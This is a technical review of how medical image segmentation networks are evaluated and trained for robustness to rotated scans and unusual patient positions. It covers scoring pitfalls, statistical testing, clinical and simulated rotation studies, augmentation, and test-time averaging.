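When a network returns no mask, the Dice score is 0 but the distance scores are undefined. *Text-Guided Medical Image Segmentation via Residual Aggregation and Dense Alignment Representations* leaves such images out of its HD95 average. In a rotation test, this removes the worst failures. If a network outlines an organ with an HD95 of 3 mm in 80 rotated scans and returns no mask for the other 20, its average HD95 is still 3 mm.

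Leaving out missing masks can even make the average score rise with the angle. Suppose all ten patients in a test have a Dice score of 0.80 at 20 degrees. At 40 degrees, the network finds the organ in only four of them, each with a score of 0.85. The average over the returned masks rises to 0.85, but the average over all ten patients falls to 0.34 if missing masks count as 0. This matters for commercial products because at least one tool described in the next section returned only the organs it had located.

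A missing mask should count as a failure whenever the organ is in the image. For HD95, the tester can treat the missing value as infinite and report the median, which stays finite if the network finds the organ in more than half of the scans. If the rotation has moved the organ out of the frame, an empty mask is correct, and the tester should leave the scan out of these scores.

Averages can hide rare failures even when every mask is present. If 97 scans have an IoU of 0.90 and three have 0.05, the mean is 0.87, and the median and 5th percentile are both 0.90. Only the lowest scores and the failure rate of 3% reveal the problem. Rajamani, Rajamani and colleagues (2023), in *Toward detecting and addressing corner cases*, found the same pattern in cardiac MRI, where models with a better average Dice score could return completely wrong or anatomically impossible masks in a few difficult cases.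 In Basu's (2026) *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, the mean Dice score on CT slices of the spleen was 0.91, but three slices scored 0.000. Basu inspected the worst slices and found that most showed little or no spleen, so the failures are less alarming than the zeros suggest.

Calculating a failure rate requires a threshold, which the tester should set for each organ before seeing the results. Basu counted a Dice score below 0.5 as a failure. That is lenient for a large organ, where even a mask scoring 0.7 would need extensive correction.

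An average over angles also depends on the range of angles tested. For example, a network with an IoU of 0.90 up to 20 degrees in either direction and 0 beyond, tested in steps of 5 degrees, averages 0.62 from −30 to 30 degrees but 0.22 from −90 to 90. Plotting the score against the angle avoids this ambiguity and shows where the network begins to fail. The most useful plot shows the median, the worst case and the failure rate at each angle. The tester can also report each patient's lowest score within the range of angles that a clinic expects.

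### The patient as the statistical unit

Testing one scan from each of 30 patients at 37 rotations gives 1,110 scores, but the scores from one patient are not independent. If the network segments one patient's anatomy poorly, it will probably do so at several angles. Treating all 1,110 scores as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

*Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* compares two segmentation methods on 15 images at five angles each. Its t-test uses all 75 image-angle pairs and gives t = 5.50, with a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good) of about one in a million. If the difference between the methods were the same at all five angles for each image, the test would effectively have only 15 observations. Then t would shrink by a factor of √5 to about 2.5, and p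 would be about 0.03. The correct p-value is probably between these two.

Slices cause the same problem. Basu's 1,051 slices come from only 41 scans, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean Dice score, 0.909 to 0.919, treats every slice as independent. If each patient contributes m scores with a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean grows by roughly

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With about 26 slices per scan and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 6. This makes the interval √6 ≈ 2.4 times as wide, or about 0.90 to 0.93.

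#### Paired tests

A rotation sweep scores every patient at every angle, so the tester can calculate each patient's change in score and test those changes. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the losses outweigh the gains. It suits overlap scores because it does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. Xiong and colleagues used this test. Chen, Du and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different patients. This usually makes it less able to detect a small but consistent difference.

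For failures, McNemar's test uses only the patients whose result changed. Suppose six patients fail only after the rotation and none fails only before it. If rotation had no effect, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 0.03. With five such patients, the probability would be about 0.06, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

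With six patients, the exact signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/32, however large the losses are. The main test set of Luu and colleagues contains 12 scans but only six patients, so this limit applies when the test is done by patient.

Testing many angles also produces false alarms. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a network unaffected by rotation would appear to fail at about two of 36 angles. The tester can name one main comparison in advance, such as 0 against 20 degrees, or correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. Basu made ten comparisons (five types of image change at two levels each) and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Some image changes still had a significant effect, but none moved the mean Dice score by as much as 0.01, so a significant p-value did not indicate a large loss.

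#### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows both the size of the loss and the uncertainty about it. According to André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, the FDA requires intervals in submissions for AI-enabled devices. The bootstrap is a common way to compute them, and for a rotation sweep it has four steps:

1. Draw as many patients as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
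2. Take all the angles, slices and organs of each drawn patient together.
3. Calculate the result of interest, such as the mean change in IoU between 0 and 20 degrees.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) shows how to check whether the choice of sampling unit matters. Its main analysis draws single images. A second draws whole video sequences, because the 681 colonoscopy test images form only 273 clusters. A third draws by person from the 474 people in a set of chest images.

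André and colleagues compared several methods on 24 segmentation and classification tasks and found that a reliable confidence interval requires between a few dozen and several thousand patients, depending on the score and on how researchers combine it. The interval's width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many. The standard deviation of the Dice score doesn't shrink in this way, because it describes how much the score varies between patients. A result such as "0.85 ± 0.04" is therefore ambiguous unless researchers specify whether "± 0.04" is a confidence interval or a standard deviation.

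The bootstrap doesn't give a useful interval for the failure rate when a test finds no failures, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from 0 to 0. An exact binomial calculation avoids this problem. It shows that after no failures in 30 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the one-sided 95% limit). To bring that limit below 1%, a tester would need 299 patients without a failure, and testing the same 30 patients at more angles is no substitute for testing more patients.

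## What tests on patients and on rotated images have found

Few patients lie in unusual positions, so tests on real scans have included far fewer than 299 patients. A study at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, included eight patients with an abnormal neck tilt. A study at MedAustron, an Austrian centre for proton and carbon-ion therapy, included 72 scans of patients who lay on one side, rotated or prone. Other researchers have rotated the images instead.

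### Bent necks and seven commercial tools

Brooks, Harmsen and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of neck tilt on the accuracy*, compared seven commercial tools on planning CTs of 35 Mayo Clinic patients with head and neck cancer. They measured the tilt by first finding the spinal cord between the first and fourth neck vertebrae with an eighth tool, TotalSegmentator. Principal component analysis of the cord's voxels then gave the direction in which they spread out most. The neck tilt is the angle between this direction and the scan's head-to-foot axis, seen from the side. This measures the bend of the neck, which the angle of the skull alone can miss.

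A medical physicist set the limits of normal neck tilt at 5 degrees of extension and 20 degrees of flexion, the 12th and 88th percentiles, so that eight patients would count as abnormal. The abnormal group includes both patients with necks bent backwards and patients with necks bent forwards, one of them by 66 degrees.

All seven tools outlined the parotid glands less accurately in the abnormal group. The differences were statistically significant for the Dice score, the surface Dice with a 2 mm tolerance, and the mean distance between outlines. The tools showed no consistent difference between the groups for the brainstem, submandibular glands, optic nerves or brachial plexus (the nerves that run from the neck to the arm). Brooks and colleagues suggest that the skull holds the brainstem and optic nerves in place, while the parotid glands shift with the neck.

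Finding no effect on other organs is weak evidence that their segmentation accuracy is unaffected. With eight patients in one group and 27 in the other, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy.

The parotid result is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine structures and seven tools allow up to 63 comparisons for each score, and about three of those would be significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05. But chance alone is unlikely to produce significant results for the same two glands with every tool. Still, the seven tools' results are not independent, because all the tools segmented the same eight abnormal patients and were compared with the same reference contours. Brooks and colleagues point out that clinicians may outline unusual anatomy less consistently. If the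 reference contours for those eight patients were less accurate, all seven tools would appear to perform worse. However, specialists had reviewed and edited the contours without the usual time pressure, which makes large errors less likely.

For three of the tools, the study also used each patient's existing treatment plan to compare the mean dose inside the reference contour of each parotid gland with the mean dose inside the tool's outline. The median difference was larger in the abnormal group for all three tools and both glands. After the researchers excluded glands that received less than 5 Gy, only seven abnormal cases remained on each side. They had picked these three tools because their outlines differed consistently between the groups, so the dose result cannot be generalized to the other four.

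### One product in eight patient positions

Chen and colleagues collected 137 planning CTs of 98 MedAustron patients and segmented them with version 2.0.0.45 of a model from RaySearch Laboratories, which makes the centre's planning software. The model consists of several 3D U-Net-type networks. RaySearch had trained them only on scans of adults lying straight on their backs. The augmentation included shifts and elastic deformations, but it rotated the scans by no more than 5 degrees.

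In 31 of the scans, the patient lay straight and supine, and in another 34 the neck was bent far back. The other 72 showed patients lying on one side (29), supine but rotated to the left or right (33), or prone (10).

In straight supine patients, the brainstem's Dice score was about 0.9 and its mean HD95 was 4.2 mm, which is about how far one clinician's outline is from another's. In patients with the neck bent back, the mean Dice score was 0.8. The tool did much worse on patients lying on their left side (mean HD95 56 mm) and on the left-turned prone group (53 mm), where it put the mask in a different part of the head.

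Results varied more for patients who were supine but rotated. When patients were rotated to the left, the left parotid gland had a mean Dice score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. That is close to the largest spread possible for a score between 0 and 1, so the tool probably outlined the gland well in some of these patients and missed it completely in others.

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the localisation stage. The tool returned no mask when this stage failed to find the organ, and sometimes the stage located the organ in the wrong place. The published averages leave out the cases with no mask, so they overstate the tool's accuracy.

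The tool also sometimes confused left and right eyes and lenses when patients lay on their side, although these structures are easy to outline on CT. After a quarter-turn about the head-to-foot axis, one eye lies above the other, so a network that distinguishes the eyes by their left-right position in the image array can no longer tell which is which.

The tool also made errors when a patient had a bite positioner or a breathing tube in the mouth. It still drew the oral cavity in its usual shape for a supine patient, which shows how strongly the networks had learned typical anatomy.

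The tool worked better on small heads than on rotated ones. RaySearch had trained it only on adults, but its accuracy did not differ significantly between the 95 adult and 42 child scans for any of the 11 organs compared.

#### Why the two studies disagree about bent necks

The MedAustron study found no significant difference between straight and bent-back necks for any organ. The mean Dice score of the left parotid gland was higher with the neck bent back (0.9 against 0.7), which seems to contradict the Mayo result.

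The straight group's HD95 for that gland, 20.9 mm with a standard deviation of 42.9 mm, suggests why. A spread that large requires a few masks very far from the gland. These gross errors in the usual position worsen the group's average and could hide a smaller effect of neck tilt. Chen and colleagues also sorted patients by position instead of measuring the angle, used a stricter threshold for significance, and had no group with the neck bent forwards. The Mayo study is therefore the better evidence on neck tilt, despite its small size.

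MedAustron put the tool into use for 13 of the 16 organs. It based the decision on 20 scans of straight or bent-back patients, in which two radiation technologists judged that these organs typically needed minor corrections or none. The dose comparison used the same 20 scans, so the study does not show how the severe failures would have affected a treatment plan. All these scores come from one version of the model. A later version may have a different localisation stage or different training scans, so a hospital has to test the version it intends to use.

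### Supine and prone patients in the same orientation

The MedAustron failures may have come from the turning of the body, the change in tissue shape, or both. In *A study of positioning orientation effect on segmentation accuracy*, Men, Boimel and colleagues (2018) removed the effect of turning so that they could measure the effect of the shape change. They used planning CTs of 100 patients with rectal cancer, 50 supine and 50 prone, and rotated every supine image by 180 degrees to make a "virtual prone" image.

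Virtual prone images (Rx) and real prone images (R(Dx)) have the same orientation, so if a network works on one kind and fails on the other, the difference is mainly due to the change in tissue shape.

The researchers trained networks on virtual prone images, on real prone images, or on both, and tested each network on patients it had not seen. The structures were the bladder, the femurs and the clinical target volume, which is the region that the radiation has to treat. The main network was ResNet-101, which segments the scan slice by slice. Its mean Dice scores were:

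| Training patients | Target: supine | Target: prone | Bladder: supine | Bladder: prone | Femurs: supine | Femurs: prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supine | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Prone | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Training on the opposite position lowered the target's score by 0.07 in supine patients and by 0.12 in prone ones. The bladder's score fell by 0.03 in both groups, and the femurs' score did not change. A U-Net showed the same pattern. Averaged over both positions, its target score was 0.82 after training on the same position and 0.75 after training on the opposite one, while its femur score stayed at 0.89.

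Men and colleagues explain the differences by how much each structure deforms and how clear its border is. Femurs are rigid and stand out against soft tissue. The bladder changes shape but keeps a visible border that a network can follow. The target also deforms, and its border is much less distinct.

All three kinds of network were tested on the same patients, so a harder group of patients can't explain the losses. Differences in the reference contours could explain some of them. Physicians use some judgement in deciding where the target ends, and if they judged differently for prone patients, a network trained on supine patients would have learned to draw contours that don't match the prone references. The half-turn also doesn't remove the difference in the scanner table's position.

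Training on both positions removed the loss. Those networks learned from 80 patients instead of 40, so the extra data may have helped, but mixing positions did no harm. The study doesn't include supine images in their original orientation, so it can't show how much worse the networks would have done if the prone patients had also been the other way up.

### Simulated rotation of CT, MRI and dental scans

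#### Abdominal CT

Simulated rotation of abdominal scans has caused fairly small losses in segmentation accuracy. In one test, researchers trained a convolutional network to segment the liver, spleen and both kidneys, using 70 planning CTs of patients in a consistent position. They then rotated the test scans about each of the three axes by up to 20 degrees in either direction.

The Dice scores hardly changed with rotations of up to 5 degrees. At 20 degrees, they fell by 0.009 to 0.074, depending on the organ and the axis, and the drop was about the same in both directions. Since ordinary placement stays within about 20 degrees, small errors in positioning would have lowered this network's scores only slightly on average.

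Changing the size of the scans lowered the Dice score more. Shrinking them to as little as 0.7 times their original size lowered it by up to 0.209, while enlarging them to as much as 1.3 times lowered it by at most 0.069. The scores stayed nearly constant between 0.9 and 1.1 times the original size.

#### Stroke lesions on MRI

In *SAN-Net*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2023) rotated brain MRI slices by up to 45 degrees. Their networks segment stroke lesions in ATLAS, a public collection of 229 patients from nine hospitals and research centres. Every brain in ATLAS was already aligned to a standard template, so the networks had seen brains in almost exactly one orientation. For the rotation test, they trained the networks on eight sites and tested them on the 27 patients from the ninth. The mean Dice score was 0.440 without rotation, 0.433 at 15 degrees, 0.416 at 30 degrees and 0.357 at 45 degrees.

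It is unclear which network these scores describe. The paper attributes them to SAN-Net, its new design, but the scores at 0 degrees match those of its ordinary U-Net to four decimal places. SAN-Net had a Dice score of 0.532 on the same patients. If all four scores come from the U-Net, a 45-degree rotation lowered its Dice score by 0.08. If only the 0-degree score does, SAN-Net's Dice score fell by 0.10 at 15 degrees and by 0.18 at 45 degrees.

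The gradual decline from 0 to 30 degrees fits the U-Net better. SAN-Net would also be especially sensitive to rotation, because it cuts each slice down the middle and segments the two halves separately. The cut separates the two sides of the brain in an upright image, but after a 45-degree rotation each half of the image contains parts of both sides.

If the first reading is correct, a 45-degree rotation causes a small loss. One reason may be that stroke lesions have no fixed place or direction. In ATLAS, 48% of them are in the left hemisphere and 44% in the right, so a network gains little from learning where they usually lie. This network's performance also had less room to fall than most, since it found only about 40% of the lesion tissue in the upright images.

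#### Dental surface scans

Networks that label teeth lost far more. Saragih tested them on 3D-IOSSeg, a set of 180 scans taken inside the mouth. Each scan is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and the network labels every triangle as gum or as a particular tooth. The table gives the mean IoU, in percent, for three existing networks. The last test rotated the scans around a random axis by a random angle of up to 90 degrees.

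| Network | Upright | 15° | 40° | Random axis and angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-TGCN | 81.1 | 76.5 | 52.3 | 45.6 |
| PTv3 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 50.2 | 45.1 |
| DGCNN | 65.9 | 58.1 | 37.9 | 28.2 |

Fast-TGCN, a model designed for dental scans, was trained on rotations of up to 27 degrees. It lost about 5 points at 15 degrees and 29 points at 40 degrees.

Results at large angles were worse than the average for random rotations. About 30% of the angles between −90 and 90 degrees lie within the training range. If Fast-TGCN kept an IoU of 76% at those angles, as it did at 15 degrees, its average at the other angles was about 32%. Saragih describes this as a stress test, not an estimate of how scans are oriented in practice. The networks also work on surface coordinates instead of voxels, so their scores can't predict those of a CT network.

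### Promptable foundation models

A promptable model needs the user to indicate what to outline, for example by drawing a box around an organ. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM). It is a foundation model, meaning its developers trained it on a very large and varied collection of images so that others could adapt it to their own tasks. MedSAM and SAM-Med2D are versions of SAM for medical images.

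Cui and colleagues tested both medical versions in 2026 but did not report a separate score for rotation. After full fine-tuning, in which training adjusts all of a model's weights, MedSAM lost an average of 0.021 IoU over the 12 general image changes, one of which was rotation. If the other 11 had no effect, a loss of 0.25 from rotation alone would produce the same average. The loss from rotation was probably much smaller, because the paper names pixelation as the most damaging of the general changes.

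The benchmark shows that the method of adaptation affects robustness in general. The average loss over all image changes was 0.025 with full fine-tuning and 0.048 with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. It is unclear whether this difference holds for rotation.

The benchmark's images also limit what it can show about turned patients. The models segmented skin lesions, bowel polyps, brain tumours, and the optic disc and cup at the back of the eye. Most of these are compact shapes that keep their label in any orientation. Kidneys or parotid glands would be a harder test, because a network has to find them among neighbouring structures and label them as left or right.

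Basu lists patient positioning as one reason CT scans differ between hospitals, but tested SAM only with changes in noise, sharpness, contrast, brightness and resolution. The study's stable scores are therefore not evidence of how SAM performs on rotated images.

A realistic rotation test would also need to change the study's set-up. Basu drew each box from the reference mask, so SAM always received the correct location. In a rotation test, such a box would turn with the organ, and the model would not have to find the organ itself, the task at which the MedAustron tool most often failed. The result would show only how well the model outlines a turned organ that has already been located. In a clinic, a person or another network has to place the box, and the test should include that step.

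### Why some losses are small and others severe

These studies are difficult to compare because they differ in network, angle, organ and score. Saragih's data allow a cleaner comparison. DGCNN, a general network for 3D shapes, segmented the surfaces of the teeth, the brain's blood vessels and the liver after training with the same range of rotations for each. On the blood vessels, it had to separate an aneurysm (a bulge in the wall) from the vessel it grows on. On the liver, it had to find the ridge and the falciform ligament, which attaches the organ to the front of the abdomen. The table gives the IoU in percent.

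| Structure | Upright | 15° | 40° | Share of the upright score lost at 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel beside the aneurysm | 94.6 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 3% |
| Aneurysm | 80.6 | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11% |
| Liver ridge | 42.3 | 41.6 | 28.0 | 34% |
| Teeth and gums | 65.9 | 58.1 | 37.9 | 42% |
| Falciform ligament | 21.4 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 80% |

An aneurysm bulges whichever way the vessel runs, so its local shape is enough to identify it. The aneurysm scans also come in arbitrary orientations, so a network trained on them can't learn to rely on a particular one. The livers all face roughly the same way, and both liver structures lie at the front, so orientation helps identify them unless the scan is rotated.

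Another experiment supports this explanation. When Saragih gave a network the raw coordinates of each point, which reveal the scan's orientation, its results improved for livers and teeth but worsened for aneurysms. MeshGraphCNN, the most accurate network on upright ligaments, also lost the most accuracy when the ligaments were rotated. Its Dice score fell from 44% to 6% at 40 degrees, below the scores of the two networks it had beaten.

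For teeth, much of the loss probably comes from wrong labels. At 40 degrees, Fast-TGCN's IoU fell from 95% to 85% for the gums, but from 87% to 42% for one group of canines. Neighbouring teeth look alike, and a perfect outline with the wrong label gets an IoU of 0, as with swapped kidneys. The left–right confusion of the eyes at MedAustron is the same kind of error. These errors can be corrected by relabelling the mask, whereas a misplaced brainstem mask has to be redrawn.

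A localisation stage can turn a partial loss of accuracy under rotation into a complete failure. A network that works on the whole scan may lose part of an organ's border as the angle grows, so its score declines gradually, as in the abdominal test. If a localisation stage picks the wrong region, the organ's score drops to 0 at once. The average over many patients can still decline smoothly, because each additional patient in whom the stage fails lowers it only slightly.

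Changes in tissue shape seem to matter less than orientation for the most severe losses. When orientation was held constant, Dice scores for the supine and prone patients of Men and colleagues differed by at most 0.12. The brainstem barely changes shape when a patient turns over, since the skull surrounds it, yet its score at MedAustron fell by about 0.8. The two studies involve different body regions and networks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that orientation and the localisation errors it caused were the main problem.

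If so, rotating the scan back to the usual supine orientation before segmentation should restore most of the brainstem's score. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users do this but did not test it on their side-lying and prone scans. Rotation would help much less with the parotid glands when the neck is bent.

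## Training on transformed images and averaging predictions

Rotating a scan back to the usual orientation before segmentation only works if someone knows how far the patient has turned. Augmentation avoids this requirement, because the network learns from turned scans during training. For a training scan x with reference mask y, the software takes five steps:

1. It draws a transformation T at random, such as a rotation of 12 degrees about the head-to-foot axis.
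2. It applies T to the scan and to the mask.
3. It runs the network on the transformed scan.
4. It computes the loss L, a number that grows as the output f(Tx) departs from the transformed mask Ty. Many developers use one minus the Dice score.
5. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss.

If step 2 left out the mask, the network would learn to leave its own mask behind whenever the organ moved. The next time the same scan comes up, the software draws a new T. Over many passes through N scans, training therefore lowers the average

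$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_T\big[L\big(f(Tx_i),\, Ty_i\big)\big],$$

where the symbol 𝔼 stands for the mean over the transformations that the software can draw. A network with zero loss on a scan and on its transformed copy satisfies f(Tx) = Ty = T f(x), which is the equation for equivariance. But a low average over the training scans still leaves room for failure at a particular angle or on a new patient.

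### Choosing angles, probabilities and axes

Default rotation angles differ between software libraries. By default, TorchIO's RandomAffine rotates a scan by up to 10 degrees either way about each of the three axes, scales each axis by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and does not shift the scan. These settings cover about half of the 20 degrees that Diaz and colleagues give for ordinary placement. KonfAI, another framework for medical imaging networks, draws angles from 0 to 360 degrees by default. For rotation about one axis, only one in nine of the rotated copies lies within 20 degrees of the original orientation. A vendor's statement that a product was trained "with rotation" is therefore of little use without the range of angles.

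Covering a wide range of rotations in three dimensions requires many training copies. If a developer divides the possible orientations into cells about 10 degrees wide in each direction, rotations of up to 30 degrees either way about each axis fill 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells, while all possible orientations fill about 15,000. Spreading the same number of copies evenly over all orientations leaves about one seventieth as many in each cell, and most of the copies show poses that no patient will adopt.

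In *Deep learning for high-throughput quantification of oligodendrocyte ensheathment at single-cell resolution*, Xu, Chitsaz and colleagues (2019) found such a drawback in microscope images. Their U-Net outlined the sheaths that brain cells wrap around parallel artificial fibres. When they trained it on randomly rotated images, it learned much more slowly, and its IoU levelled off at a lower value after 16 days of training. It also measured shorter sheaths than the human expert did. However, rotating the test images made little difference to its results.

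The probability of rotating a training image matters as well. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Rotation Robustness in Remote Sensing Image Segmentation*, trained U-Nets on aerial images with different probabilities of a quarter-turn. The mean IoU on one dataset, in percent, was:

| Probability of rotation in training | Upright test images | Test images turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|
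| 0 | 74.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.25 | 74.8 | 63.1 |
| 0.5 | 67.1 | 64.3 |

Raising the probability of rotation from 0.25 to 0.5 improved the score by 1.2 points on turned images but lowered it by 7.7 points on upright ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that heavy augmentation removes useful regularities, such as roads that mostly run along the compass directions. That is plausible, but the loss is surprisingly large, because about 62% of the training images were still upright at the higher setting if the four possible angles, which included 0 degrees, were equally likely. The researchers do not report the spread over repeated training runs, and they did not test 0.5 on their second dataset, where a probability of 0.25 improved the results on upright images too. Aerial images are also a poor guide to the right setting for CT. Still, the study is a good reason to test a network on both upright and turned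 scans after any change in augmentation.

Among changes to the axes, left–right mirroring is the main difficulty because it can confuse a network whose labels name a side. Rokuss, Baumgartner and colleagues turned off mirroring in their nnU-Net entry to AortaSeg24, a challenge on segmenting the aorta, but otherwise used heavy augmentation. Keeping the mirrored copies and swapping "left" and "right" in their masks also avoids the confusion, but it teaches the network to name organs by their side of the array, which fails on mirrored files.

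#### Angles and postures outside the training range

Augmentation does not guarantee good results at angles absent from training, as Saragih's dental networks show: their scores fell at 40 degrees. Some benefit does carry over between angles. Huang and colleagues trained their networks only on quarter-turns, yet augmentation also made the scores steadier in tests at 15-degree steps. Testers have to measure how much carries over, preferably at angles outside the training range.

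Rotating an image cannot change the shape of the tissue in it, so the networks of Men and colleagues needed real prone scans as well as supine ones in their training data to segment the target equally well in both positions.

### Rotated copies for multiple sclerosis lesions

Some developers add rotated scans simply to enlarge a small dataset. Szekely-Kohn, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of a convolutional neural network in segmenting multiple sclerosis lesions*, tested how far this helps. They trained a 3D U-Net on brain MRI from 15 patients and tested it on 38 others. Instead of drawing new angles during training, they added one, two or three fixed sets of copies, turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. For comparison, they enlarged the training set by the same factor with plain duplicates of the original scans, and they trained each version five times. On FLAIR, a type of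 MRI that shows these lesions as bright spots, the mean Dice scores were:

| Training scans | With turned copies | With duplicates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals + 90° | 0.581 | 0.573 | 0.03 |
| Originals + 90° + 180° | 0.572 | 0.569 | 0.15 |
| Originals + 90° + 180° + 270° | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.92 |

One added set raised the score from 0.573 to 0.581, but further sets brought it back down. Szekely-Kohn and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted to the scanners at the three hospitals in the training set, since the test set also included a fourth hospital. Alternatively, they suggest that the rotated copies may have made the task harder, because lesions vary in shape and location but brain anatomy is fixed, and rotation disrupts the arrangement the network relies on.

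The design can't establish either explanation. Overfitting to three hospitals should lower scores at the fourth, but the paper does not give scores by hospital. Disrupted anatomy should do more harm with quarter-turns than with small rotations, but the study did not try small rotations. The score with duplicates, which contain no turned brains, also fell, from 0.573 to 0.569, when the researchers tripled the originals. That difference was not statistically significant, but it fits overfitting better than disrupted anatomy. The comparison does support a small gain from one set of turned copies and no detectable gain over duplicates from two or three.

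Even the small gain is somewhat uncertain. On proton-density images, another type of MRI, the paper reports a mean of 0.586 with one added set of rotated copies and 0.585 with duplicates. The minimum, quartiles and maximum listed beside the 0.586 should be the scores of the five runs, but they average only 0.580. The 0.586 is probably a misprint, in which case the rotated copies did not help on these images.

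The Dice scores are also averages over lesions and background. If the background's score is close to 1, as it usually is when lesions fill little of the scan, the score for lesions alone rose from about 0.15 to about 0.16. All the test scans were in their usual orientation, so the study doesn't show whether the turned copies made the network more robust to rotation.

An earlier study of the same dataset reported a 6% gain from similar augmentation. Szekely-Kohn and colleagues attribute this larger gain mainly to how that study split its data. It shuffled individual slices before splitting them, so nearly identical slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. Testers should check that claims about augmentation are based on data split by patient.

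### Training on several chest organs together

A network may also become more robust to rotation if it learns to outline neighbouring organs at the same time. *A research on the improved rotational robustness for thoracic organ delineation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared three U-Nets that each segmented one organ (the lungs, the heart or the spinal cord) with a single U-Net that segmented all three. The joint network used the same layers for all three organs, except the last layer, and trained on the sum of the three Dice losses.

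The networks were trained and tuned on 1,240 CT slices from 61 patients who lay straight. One test set contained 3,000 slices from 171 other patients, with each slice rotated by a random angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction. The other contained scans of 35 patients who were physically rotated on the table, by 1.5 to 9.34 degrees.

On the artificially rotated slices, the single-organ networks returned 669 empty masks and the joint network returned 34. Every slice showed all three organs, so an empty mask was always an error. If the counts cover all 9,000 masks, the share of empty masks fell from 7.4% to 0.4%. The joint network also outlined the lungs and spinal cord better, and the heart about equally well. Among the networks trained without rotation augmentation, it was also the best on the 35 rotated patients, although their small rotation angles make that a mild test.

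Zhang and colleagues argue that the joint network uses more of the surrounding tissue to identify each organ. In one slice, the lung network labelled a region outside the lungs as lung, and its internal values showed that it had barely used the nearby heart. The joint network did use the heart, and it avoided the error. This evidence comes from individual images, so it illustrates the idea more than it proves it. The test sets also contained no unrotated slices for comparison, so some of the 669 empty masks might have occurred even without rotation.

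Rotation augmentation helped more than joint training. In both test sets, single-organ networks trained on slices rotated by up to 30 degrees did better than the joint network trained on unrotated slices. Combining the two methods improved the result further in some cases. However, the augmentation covered exactly the same range of angles as the artificial test, so the comparison can't show which method works better beyond 30 degrees.

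### Averaging over turned copies

A developer can also use transformed copies after training. In test-time augmentation, the software makes K transformed copies of a new scan, segments each one, turns the outputs back and averages them:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k^{-1} f(T_k x).$$

Here f returns a probability at each voxel, and the final mask contains the voxels where the average exceeds 0.5.

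Averaging helps when most of the predictions for the transformed copies are right and their errors differ. If each of three predictions labels a voxel correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 0.97. If that probability is only 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.35, so voting makes the result worse. In practice the gain is smaller, because the same network makes all the predictions and their errors are not independent.

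*Automatic Brain Tumor Segmentation using Convolutional Neural Networks with Test-Time Augmentation* (2018) reports that averaging predictions over flipped, rotated and scaled copies of each scan improved the accuracy of several kinds of network. The networks had trained with the same transformations, so the copies resembled their training data.

#### One right vote and three wrong ones

Take a network that finds the brainstem only when the head is upright in the array, and average it over four quarter-turns. At a voxel inside the brainstem, the outputs might be:

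| Copy | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "brainstem" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The network labels the voxel correctly without averaging, but averaging lowers the voxel's predicted value below 0.5 and removes it from the mask. If this happens throughout the brainstem, the mask omits the organ entirely.

The three wrong masks may also disappear if the network leaves its mask in the usual place in the array, as the heart network of Ankenbrand and colleagues tended to do. Turning the outputs back then moves the three masks to different places. If they don't overlap, each place gets only one vote in four, and the final mask is empty.

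Averaging gives the same result if the patient lies on one side. Write R for a quarter-turn. Then

$$F(Rx) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} R^{-k} f(R^{k+1}x) = R\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} R^{-(k+1)} f(R^{k+1}x) = R\,F(x),$$

because four quarter-turns restore the original scan and both sums contain the same four outputs. The average is therefore exactly equivariant under quarter-turns, whatever the network, and in this example it is equally wrong in all four orientations. One of the four copies always shows the head upright, so reorienting the scan and segmenting it once would have given the correct mask.

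#### Which copies to average

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) averages predictions over six copies of each image: the original, two flips, and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The paper describes these as covering the symmetries of a square, but they leave out two of the eight, the flips across the diagonals. Without those flips, the average is not guaranteed to be exactly equivariant under 90-degree rotations.

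NVIDIA's *nnunet for pytorch*, which documents the company's version of nnU-Net, describes averaging predictions over all combinations of flips. In three dimensions there are eight, so a scan that takes 30 seconds to segment once takes four minutes with averaging. Two flips along different axes equal a half-turn, so the set includes three half-turns but no quarter-turns or small rotations.

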